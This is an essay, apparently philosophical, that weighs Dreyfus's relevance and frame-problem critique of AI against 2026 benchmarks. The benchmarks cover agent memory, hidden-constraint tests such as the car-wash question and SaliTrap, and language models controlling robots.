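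Other agents find most of what they need but also read a lot that they don't. For *ContextBench* (2026), experienced developers marked the code needed for 1,136 repairs. On a subset of these, five agents running GPT-5 opened 61 to 73 percent of the necessary files, but the developers had marked only 20 to 32 percent of the lines the agents read. The agents still fixed about half of the problems. Human programmers open useless files too, so reading unneeded code is weaker evidence of a defect particular to agents than never finding a relevant file.

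### When the right text is already there

An agent can find the right note and still not use it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that in three memory systems, 61 to 62 percent of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. In a pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that had the correct fact in context failed to act on it about half the time. The pilot used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now old model.

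Agents also follow notes they should ignore. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without a memory but failed when it had one. A language model acting as judge traced 52 percent of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. Some of these items were wrong, but others were valid lessons that the agent applied to a task they didn't fit. Dreyfus would have recognised the second kind of mistake, since he thought that knowing when to break a rule of thumb was a mark of expertise.

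Language models tend to perform worse with longer contexts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models answering questions about documents in contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model did worse with the longer context, by a median of 10.4 percentage points.

The softmax formula suggests that length alone needn't be the cause. In the bent nail example, adding a thousand words that each score −7 lowers the weight on "nail" only from 0.84 to 0.81, while adding a single word that scores 3 lowers it to 0.46. Liu (2026) tested this idea on five small models in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. With neutral filler, one model stayed at least 96 percent accurate up to 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent when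 the filler consisted of similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code.

The share of attention on the original sentence predicted the errors much better than length did, but Liu didn't test whether changing the attention changed the answers. The low scores need careful reading, because a person couldn't tell which code to choose either if a text gave several for the river and marked none as correct. More importantly, similar sentences about other things did little harm in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, so the models could ignore irrelevant material even though they couldn't resolve a contradiction that the text left open.

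An agent's notes often contradict each other because things have changed, and such contradictions can be resolved. One note may say that the picture is in the hallway, and a later one that somebody moved it to the bedroom. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on tracking such changes in contexts of up to 512,000 tokens. Leading models were nearly perfect at finding a stated fact. But in tasks such as following balls under cups as the cups are swapped, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies at the greatest length. Each swap is easy to follow, but missing one can make the answer wrong. Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code for these tasks, which an agent could normally do, and stronger models have come out since.

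These results make it implausible that attention has completely solved the relevance problem. But they don't support the regress objection, because the models respond promptly, though sometimes to the wrong thing, and nothing suggests that they get stuck choosing which rule to consult.

### What Dreyfus expected of neural networks

Newell and Simon wrote that the main evidence for their view of intelligence was that nobody had a specific rival account of how it might work. Neural networks supplied one. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) discusses a network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its units roughly matched features people would name, such as generation or nationality, but most matched nothing anyone could put into words. The brothers took this as evidence for their view that intelligent behaviour needs no theory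 of its domain.

Their doubts concerned generalisation. A network should respond to new cases as it did to old ones of the same type, but cases can be grouped into types in more than one way. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one can say that it failed to generalise or, equally well, that it learned a different type. Its designer can restrict the types it is able to learn, but they argued that it then has only the intelligence built in for one setting and lacks the common sense to adapt to others. To learn human groupings for itself, it would have to share "our needs, desires, and emotions" and have a humanlike body.

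In the 1992 introduction, Dreyfus added that when a person chooses the training examples, that person supplies the intelligence. The network cannot detect when the world has changed and its training no longer applies, as happened with economic forecasts in the 1973 oil crisis. He also thought that machines learning by trial and error would face a version of the regress that he called the circularity of relevance.

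His example was a baseball manager who sends in a substitute batter and wins the game. The team's owner complains that, according to the computer, the substitute had the lower batting average. The manager replies that the substitute's average was higher in day games, and this was a day game. The owner answers that it was lower against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. More facts would only prolong the argument. A machine could gather statistics on which facts tend to matter, but some facts matter only in combination with others, and 30 yes-or-no facts can combine in over a billion ways.

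Transformers avoid this explosion because they don't keep separate statistics for each combination. They use the same learned numbers to score combinations that never came up in training. Dreyfus also thought that a network would need a breakthrough before it could view each new input in light of recent events. Transformers do this fairly well by using their context, so what a transformer has just read about a left-handed pitcher affects how it processes the next batting average. Dreyfus was right that a breakthrough was needed, but he considered substantial progress highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, and the transformer arrived 25 years later.

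Durt and colleagues argue that a network without a body can learn what people find similar by learning patterns in how they use language. Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so a model can learn that a hammer is more like a mallet than a teacup without having held any of them. They stress that writing captures only part of how people use language, and that readers fill in much of what is missing. In their view, the success of these models shows how patterned language is, not that the models understand anything.

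This explains the models' competence well, but it doesn't rule out understanding, because a person's sense of what is similar also has a history that explains it. It also suggests that Dreyfus was half right. The similarities come from beings with bodies and needs, but a network can learn many of them from what those beings have written, much as Madeleine learned from books. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network can also learn physical facts too obvious for anyone to write down.

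### Deep Blue's stored games

Martin and Williams find an early example of this kind of borrowing in Deep Blue. The chess computer stored 700,000 past grandmaster games. It checked whether the current position had occurred in any of them, which move the player had made and how the game had ended. A formula combined these results with how often players had chosen the move, how highly they were ranked, and whether commentators had marked it as good or bad. Deep Blue gave a bonus to moves that did well, and in some positions it played the proven move without calculating ahead.

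Deep Blue could therefore use the experts' know-how without anyone stating it, a possibility Dreyfus's argument about chess leaves out. Martin and Williams argue that language models extend this use of know-how from chess moves to almost everything people write. They regard such a machine and the people it depends on as a single system, an "extended-mind cyborg".

The 1965 report does omit this, but Dreyfus later considered something similar. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) discusses the theory that experts remember tens of thousands of cases and match new situations against them. It rejects the theory both as an account of people and as a plan for machines. The theory doesn't explain how to measure the similarity of two cases, or what to do when similar cases suggest different responses. Deep Blue handled the first problem by looking for exact matches,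 which are common in chess openings, and its programmers handled the second by writing a formula. Neither solution would work for hanging pictures, because the walls, tools and households are never quite the same twice.

Language models are therefore less like Deep Blue than Martin and Williams suggest. Training on text has adjusted their connection strengths so that they can respond to sentences nobody has written before, usually without finding a stored text that matches. This is closer to the learning that the Dreyfus brothers favoured. In the same 1992 article, the brothers saw no obvious theoretical reason why neural networks couldn't succeed at chess, where bodily needs hardly matter.

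Still, the comparison with Deep Blue exposes a gap in Dreyfus's thinking that goes well beyond chess. At the end of his 1992 introduction, he wrote that programmers must either write down everything people understand by being human or build a device enough like a person to learn as people do. Both seemed hopeless to him. Language models take a third way, by learning from the enormous record that people have left of what they said and did. A defender of Dreyfus can say that the intelligence in that record belongs to the people who produced it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a model can't use what it has learned, since an apprentice also learns from other people and can still use that skill to hang a picture.

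### Computing relevance and caring about it

Shakeri accepts all this as engineering but denies that it refutes Dreyfus. Shakeri grants that attention can pick out relevant features without an endless series of rules, but says it does so by "mathematically *demanding* relevance through dot products rather than *caring* about it". (A dot product is the sum of products that gives a query and a key their score.) On Heidegger's account, people care because they have limited time and will die, which makes their choices matter to them. A language model has nothing at stake beyond the quantity that its training minimises.

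This doesn't defend the competence claim, and Shakeri mostly doesn't intend it to. Shakeri writes that the question has shifted from whether the machine can perform the task to what it is doing when it performs it. That is a legitimate question, but it doesn't address Dreyfus's argument about relevance, which was supposed to show that machines would fail.

Some of Shakeri's remarks do seem to predict failures. In one example, a hospital algorithm cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. Shakeri says it cannot recognise that cutting costs is the wrong aim, because it doesn't care about anything. A language model given the same instruction might well object that the policy would abandon the sickest patients. If it did, Shakeri could admit the prediction was wrong, or reply that the objection was only more calculation. The second reply would protect the theory, but the theory would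 then no longer predict what the machine can do.

The reference to dot products doesn't establish much either. A description of a worried parent's brain cells wouldn't mention caring, but the parent still cares. Shakeri answers that an animal's brain also minimises errors, but in a body that can die. A newborn zebra runs within minutes because its ancestors' survival depended on running. If that is the important difference, the argument is about having something at stake, and it would apply equally to a machine that worked in some other way.

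Shakeri's reading is therefore more useful to the goal claim. But Shakeri allows that a machine can sort the relevant from the irrelevant without caring, so defenders who adopt this reading can no longer support the claim by appealing, as Dreyfus did, to the failure of machines that have no human concerns.

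## Tests of whether language models notice unstated physical facts

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. They missed that the car has to be at the car wash, which people rarely write down. This is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that decides which action can work.

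The car-wash question tests whether models notice that a fact they already know is relevant. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version with the car wash 100 metres away twenty times, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. Jo admits that the follow-up is a strong hint, but the model could not have used it without knowing that the car had to be at the car wash.

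Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* gave each model the original question ten times in February 2026. Only five answered "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 33, including GPT-5.2, never did. The reasoning in most wrong answers was that 50 metres is a short walk and that walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

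### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In a preliminary round, two models from the search company Perplexity answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. When Wunderlich repeated the question, one of the two gave the same argument ten times but concluded each time that the user should walk.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may also be right by accident in a less obvious way, by treating driving as the safe answer to any question about walking or driving. One can test for this by asking again with the need for the car removed, for example by saying that the user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. A model that had noticed where the car needs to be will now answer "walk", while a model that always favours driving will still answer "drive".

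### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues first made this comparison on seven models whose weights anyone can download: four sizes of Qwen3, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They didn't let the models write anything. They added the word "Final:" after the question and calculated how probable "walk" and "drive" were as the next word. The score is

> s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that "walk" is more likely than "drive", and a score of 2 means that it is about seven times as likely. The researchers computed the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

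Distance shouldn't matter for the car wash, so the score should stay below zero and the curve should be flat. None of the seven models produced a flat curve. Their car-wash curves had much the same shape as their coffee curves but lay lower. At 10 metres, for instance, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. Mentioning washing a car therefore made "drive" more likely, but not by enough to outweigh a short distance.

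At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking in every wording of the car-wash question. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at all distances, but its inclination to walk still fell as the distance grew, as it did for the other models. It barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to make it prefer driving.

A distance of fifty metres is a reason to walk for coffee, but someone who understands the errand sees that it is no reason to walk to a car wash, because the car has to come too. In these models, the distance counted for about as much in both cases, and the car wash added a roughly constant amount in favour of driving. Dreyfus would have expected this kind of failure, since he held that the significance of a feature depends on the situation.

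The experiment is limited because the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and none was among the strongest of 2026. The models also sometimes followed the constraint throughout. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that didn't offer the service needed, five of six models chose the right shop at every price.

### Where an object has to be

To see how common the problem is, the same researchers wrote 500 everyday prompts and collected ten answers to each from 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In 142 of the prompts, a hidden constraint ruled out the tempting answer. Average accuracy on these prompts was 84.2 percent, but it varied widely with the kind of constraint.

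| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed at that hour | 81.7% |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. On these, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 80.6 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 60.6 percent and Llama 4 Scout 29.4 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that favoured driving at every distance, was right only 31.7 percent of the time, so its success with the car wash is little evidence that it notices such facts in general.

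Models were also more accurate when the wrong answer was less tempting. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios in three versions each, for example with the car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0 percent on the most tempting versions, 76.1 percent on the middle ones and 84.3 percent on the least tempting.

### Scenarios that differ by a word or two

The versions of the 500 prompts with and without a constraint differ in too many other ways to show whether a model tracks the constraint or merely leans towards caution. Li and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of scenarios in which a tiny edit removes the constraint. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough for a person to carry. Five trained raters judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best action in each version and the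 edit changed that action. In July 2026 they gave the pairs to ten models, seven times each.

Each model's score, called selectivity, is the rate at which it chooses the constrained action, such as driving, when the constraint holds, minus the rate at which it chooses that action when the constraint is removed. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always says "walk" scores 0 − 0 = 0. A perfect model scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action every time the constraint held, but also 18 percent of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82.

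| | Constraint holds | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Nine of the ten models scored below the human raters, whose score is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the pairs. More surprisingly, all ten models were more likely to apply a constraint that had been removed than to miss one that held. A test with only car-wash questions would not detect this error. It would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, but the model ranks fourth on selectivity.

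Walking to fetch a couch is a worse error than driving to fetch a lamp, because the walker comes home without the couch, while the driver only wastes some petrol. Selectivity weights both errors equally, so a model with a middling score may still give advice that works. Both errors still bear on Dreyfus's argument, because knowing what is relevant includes knowing when something has stopped being relevant.

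Models can also make this mistake when they grade answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade responses to the scenarios. When its instructions mentioned the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong for scenarios where that constraint no longer applied. Without that information, its grades matched the known answers every time.

Presence constraints were again the hardest to notice. When the constrained action was needed, the ten models chose it on average 73 percent of the time in the 16 presence scenarios and at least 92 percent of the time in every other kind. Results on the presence scenarios varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 47 percent.

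### Impossible requests

In Li and colleagues' pairs, one of the two options is always sensible. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) presents a harder test, SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under the sea, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't supply a plan anyway.

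The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 came next with 45.5 percent, and eight models were below 30 percent. These figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers tried each draft item on a strong model while building the benchmark, rewrote the ones it passed, and kept items that it failed.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on the pairs, passed only 14.4 percent of the time here. Choosing between two actions seems quite different from noticing, without being asked, that a request makes no sense and telling the user.

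Some answers mentioned the problem but still helped with the impossible task, including 44 percent of those from the Chinese model GLM-5.1. Wu and colleagues collected such answers from four models and retried those cases with other prompts. When they pointed out the impossibility, or asked about the underlying fact without the task, each model answered correctly over 90 percent of the time. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but that the task's framing suppresses it.

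The conclusion is plausible for these answers, though unsurprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem. It doesn't follow for answers that never mentioned it, which made up 31 percent of all answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 60 percent of those from DeepSeek R1. Some of these omissions may reflect gaps in what the models know.

### Better instructions

If a model has the relevant knowledge, the right instructions might get the model to apply it. Jo tried several on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials each. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Adding facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, raised the share of correct answers from 0 to 30 percent. Telling the model instead to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised it to 85 percent, although this added no facts.

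The step in which the model described the task apparently made the difference. It described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has stated the goal in terms of the car, the rest of the answer tends to follow from it.

The method worked much less well in a real product. In a second paper, Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 correct answers out of 100 with the same short instructions. When those instructions were inside an interview-coaching program's prompt of more than 60 lines, it was correct 0 percent of the time with one user profile and 30 percent with another. The long prompt also included an instruction to "lead with specifics", and Jo thinks this made the model answer before it had reasoned. In one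 trial it recommended walking, worked through the four steps, and finished by telling the user to drive. Jo's explanation is reasonable, but the two prompts differed in many other ways, and Jo didn't test that instruction by itself.

Li and colleagues also found that improvements on one test don't carry over well to another. On their 500 prompts, telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal raised the share of prompts it got right all ten times from 65.8 to 74.8 percent. On the pairs, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04, because the model more often applied constraints that were absent. Only one of 12 combinations of model and instruction reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the main place or resource in the question was unavailable cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53.

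The format may partly explain this. The models had to give their choice on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason silently beforehand had to choose before it could list any conditions. If Jo is right that order matters, this would weaken any instruction to think first. The pairs are still the better evidence about instructions in general, because they show when an instruction merely makes a model more cautious, which SaliTrap can't show. Wu and colleagues found that a simple instruction to check whether a task is feasible raised scores considerably, but every task in their benchmark is impossible, so the results don't show whether the instruction also leads models to object to possible tasks.

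### Sorting facts and tracking changes

Two earlier tests are closer to the frame problem as philosophers and logicians have described it. In June 2025 Oka asked 13 models to act as a city guide and direct someone to the library. The prompt listed ten facts, including that mimosas were in bloom in the park and that an apartment building might collapse at any moment. The models had to say which facts affected the route, then revise the route when a path closed and the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum.

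GPT-4o scored each answer out of 60. OpenAI's o3 came first with an average of 53.6 over five trials, followed by GPT-4o itself with 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash with 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 41.0. The small open models scored between 0 and 28. So by 2025 the better models could sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones reasonably well, at least in GPT-4o's judgment. But the prompt listed the facts, so the models didn't have to think of them, and there were only ten to sort, while Dennett's third robot had thousands of consequences to sort through.

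Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 problems about simple worlds of blocks, crates and trucks. After up to 19 actions, the models had to say what was true. Wu and Liu sorted the errors into types that match three old problems in symbolic AI:

- **The frame problem.** A model changed the state of something the action hadn't affected, or failed to update something it had.
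- **The ramification problem**, which concerns indirect effects. After someone lifted one block off another, a model failed to register that the lower block now had nothing on top of it. The robot that moved a cup and forgot the spoon inside made the same mistake.
- **The qualification problem**, which concerns the endless conditions an action may depend on. A model invented an extra condition and declared a possible action impossible, or didn't see that the stated conditions were met.

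The errors look alike but probably have different causes. A logic program goes wrong when its programmer has left out an axiom. These three models, all now old, sometimes went wrong even though the prompt spelled out the conditions and effects of every action. Having the model rewrite the full state of the world after each action helped in most cases. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 74 to 95 percent on one set of problems but lowered it from 80 to 53 percent on another.

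### A missing background, or knowledge that goes unused

A follower of Dreyfus can say that these models lack a background because they have only sentences about cars. People who own cars have driven them, parked them and gone back for forgotten keys, so where the car is shapes how they see the errand. The rival explanation is that the model has learned what it needs but doesn't always apply it, because a short distance or a row of numbers leads it to a different answer.

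Showing that a model can state the fact when asked doesn't settle the matter, because Dreyfus never attributed machines' failures to a shortage of facts. He described systems that have a fact and fail to use it, as Dennett's first robot did when it had the bomb's location in memory and still pulled the wagon out. The follow-up questions of Jo and Wu and colleagues are therefore compatible with both explanations.

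The explanations differ in what they predict as models improve. If the models lack a background that only a body can provide, more training on text should fix the familiar failures, but new ones should keep appearing. These should stay concentrated on facts that people handle without putting them into words, likely including presence constraints. If the models have the knowledge and don't use it, better training and more reasoning before the answer should reduce errors on new scenarios of every kind and make models better at dropping a constraint that no longer applies.

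So far the evidence favours unused knowledge, at least for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have no bodies, handled every presence scenario in the pairs correctly. Some newer models also improved on SaliTrap, where Claude Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by ten percentage points and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by four. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on SaliTrap than the older DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5.4 missed more presence constraints than R1 did. Models may have learned the car-wash answer from the many discussions of it online, so new scenarios are a better test.

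These results are for models available by July 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, steered a real Toyota through a course of cones in *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler), but that doesn't test whether a model would remember to bring a car when a task requires it.

People make this mistake too, which makes it harder to attribute models' errors to a missing background. For Wunderlich's article, the company Rapidata put the original question to 10,000 people, who had to press "drive" or "walk", and 28.5 percent pressed "walk". Some surely clicked at random without reading, but that would explain all the wrong answers only if 57 percent of people did it, which seems too high. More likely, many people who know how a car wash works were misled by the short distance. If so, an error on this question doesn't show that whoever made it lacks a background.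 People who take more care do much better. The trained raters chose the constrained action 96.5 percent of the time when it was needed, though on scenarios selected because the raters agreed about them.

A defender of Dreyfus can fairly reply that the people who pressed "walk" were taking a quiz, not washing a car. If they had really set out, many would have picked up their keys out of habit or seen the dirty car in the drive, and the rest would soon have realised at the car wash that they needed the car. Dreyfus's account is about people in the middle of such situations, so people's mistakes in a quiz are only weak evidence against it. Language models' mistakes in a quiz are also only weak evidence for it, since an agent with a camera and a task to finish might notice that the car is still in the drive.

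## Tests of AI agents that act on physical objects

In the autumn of 2026, several companies gave language models a camera and a robot to control. Their tests help show whether models cope better with a scene in front of them than with written questions like the one about the car wash. Dreyfus's judgments of earlier robots suggest checking whether things no designer chose in advance can come to matter to the system, whether it learns from the results of its actions, and whether it responds suitably when one kind of situation turns into another.

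### Language models at the controls

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing and running code. The robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten household and light industrial tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, pouring water through a coffee dripper and loading a washing machine. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and could keep any notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

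The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Thirty of Astra's successes came from three tasks in which it never failed: the toy piano, an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its destination. But in 90 attempts, the models got a total of only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

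The practice notes let the model learn in a limited way, without changing its connection strengths. It writes down what went wrong and reads this before the next attempt, so it resembles a novice with a notebook more than the expert driver who brakes without deciding to. Each scored attempt also starts from the same copy of the notes, so nothing the model learns in one helps it in the next.

The robot does the same tasks in different rooms. To water the plants, it must give every pot at least 60 millilitres and spill no more than a fifth of the water. Nothing else about the plants affects whether it succeeds, and nobody interrupts with new information, such as a warning that the kettle is hot. The changing rooms make the test harder than a micro-world, but it is like one in having fixed criteria for success and no interruptions.

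Models have improved quickly on real robots too. QbitAI (量子位), in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports on a test by the robotics company XDOF in which a model controls a two-armed robot and attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. The same model got no laundry into the simulated washing machine, but since it could spread out a real T-shirt, its trouble there was probably not with handling cloth in general.

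Some of XDOF's tasks come closer to what Dreyfus asked for. In one, the robot has to pull a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach. In another, it must follow an instruction hidden on a red sticky note. Pengi's programmers specified the role of every object in the penguin game, but a towel has no fixed role as a tool for fetching toys. If the instruction doesn't mention the towel, the model has to recognize that the towel is relevant. XDOF's staff still put the towel there for that purpose, so the robot never has to search a whole house for something useful.

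### What happens when something goes wrong

A person who misses a nail with a hammer adjusts the next blow. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, cites an earlier simulated-home test whose developers found that models were poor at keeping track of a task and recovering from errors.

Later systems recover better, but much depends on the software around the model. Xinzhiyuan (新智元), in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes a simulation in which testers removed parts of the control system one at a time. The complete system put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without a record of its earlier steps, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. When testers withheld feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions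 fell from 90 to 80 percent, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6.

Four layouts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result makes sense. Dreyfus's tennis player senses whether a stroke is getting better or worse. These models get similar feedback from a written or numerical report, and without it they keep acting but make no progress.

In the same simulation, a model recognised a cooking pan but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it properly. After the testers added a hint to use the handles, it lifted the pan with both hands. Xinzhiyuan concludes that models lack physical common sense. However, the hint didn't teach the model how to move its hands, so it could already grip the pan correctly but had failed to choose that grip. Similarly, the models in the car-washing example advised walking even though they had the information about where the car had to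 be.

The simulation also compared four general models with networks built specifically for robots. The general models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than one of the specialised networks at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Anthropic found a similar pattern with earlier models, which mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the body.

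Dreyfus held that deliberate problem solving rests on a layer of practised coping that involves no deliberation. He might have liked the way these robots divide the work, with a model that reasons in words selecting the next action and a trained network doing the balancing and gripping. Symbolic AI had nothing like the trained network, though the robots' design doesn't show that people work this way.

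### How a vision-language-action model works

The most ambitious networks of this kind are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and put out movements. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* describes one of them, Gemini Robotics from 2025, as the language model Gemini 2.0 with physical movement added as a new kind of output. Suppose the instruction is "pick up the hammer". Designs differ, but a typical model works like this:

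1. Software cuts each camera image into small squares, and the network turns every square into a list of numbers, as it does with a word.
2. The words of the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints become lists of numbers too.
3. Layers of attention combine them all, so the word "hammer" affects how the network processes the squares that show the hammer.
4. The network puts out the next movement, and the robot's motors carry it out.
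5. The cameras supply new images, and the process repeats, often several times a second.

Models commonly produce the movement in one of two ways. One is to treat movements as extra words. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step, developers can divide this 10-centimetre range into 256 intervals, each about 0.4 millimetres wide. Moving 1.2 centimetres to the right is then word number 159, and the model predicts it as it would predict the next word of a sentence. The other way is to produce a short series of movements at once. The model starts with random values and refines them in several passes until they form a smooth motion.

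The network, like a language model working on text, never looks up a rule about hammers, so it avoids the regress of relevance.

### Learning from text and learning from demonstrations

Robot data is scarcer than text because people have already written huge quantities of text, while robot data has to be produced for training. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains the usual method of collecting it. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. Each recording pairs what was in view with the operator's next movement, and training adjusts the model until it makes similar movements in similar scenes.

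Written instructions leave out most of the details of a movement. "Put the cup on the saucer" doesn't specify the speed, the angle or the position of the fingers, because readers already know how to handle a cup. A recording of the movement includes the speed and the angle. It may still leave out how the cup felt, but this seems to matter less than expected. The test's designer had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but the company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both with cameras alone by using more demonstrations.

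Demonstrations aren't experience in Dreyfus's sense, however. The operator learned from years of handling objects and making mistakes, and the network copies the operator's movements. If the robot drifts into a position that the demonstrations don't include, it has no example of how to get out of it. Developers can add recordings of recoveries or let the network practise by trial and error, but they usually stop changing its connection strengths after that. A robot that then drops a cup won't be more careful next time unless something else in the system keeps a record.

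*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, bears on how much a model can learn about movement from text alone. The researchers asked models from OpenAI and Google to rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated in existing surveys. Some ratings concerned features such as how pleasant a thing is. Others concerned the senses, such as how far people experience it by touch or smell, or movement, such as how far they experience it through actions of the hand and arm.

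The models' ratings were most like people's on features unrelated to the body, less like them on features related to the senses, and least like them on features related to movement. Models also trained on images gave ratings closer to people's on features related to vision.

The study supports Dreyfus in one respect. People's writing seems to contain less information about what they do with their hands than about what they like or believe, so a model that learns only from text gets a distorted picture. But the ratings are answers to a questionnaire and don't measure physical skill. A carpenter might misjudge how far using a hammer involves the torso and still drive a nail well, and a model could give accurate ratings without being able to move an arm. The improvement from images also suggests that adding a missing kind of data can fill part of the gap without giving the model a living body.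 The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study doesn't test whether recordings of movement would help with movement as images did with vision.

### Brackets in a car factory

Google DeepMind announced a newer vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on November 10, 2026. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), humanoid robots used it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to move loose metal brackets from bins into the right containers, with a success rate of 96 percent. A second model tracked the overall task, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

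Google called this a proof of concept. Song (2026) notes in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Google didn't disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they took or how fast the line was running. If the robots made only 25 attempts, the figure reflects a single failure.

A factory is arranged so that few features are relevant to the robot's task. The robot needs to know which bracket comes next and which container it goes in, and engineers settled both before it started. The job is useful, and hard for a machine with fingers, but Dreyfus never doubted that machines could do well where people had fixed the relevant features. The robot also did its learning beforehand. Song quotes the head of Apptronik, the robot's manufacturer, as saying that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved performance and that moving to the real line had reduced it only slightly. The small drop is encouraging,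 but the relevant features were the same on the real line as before.

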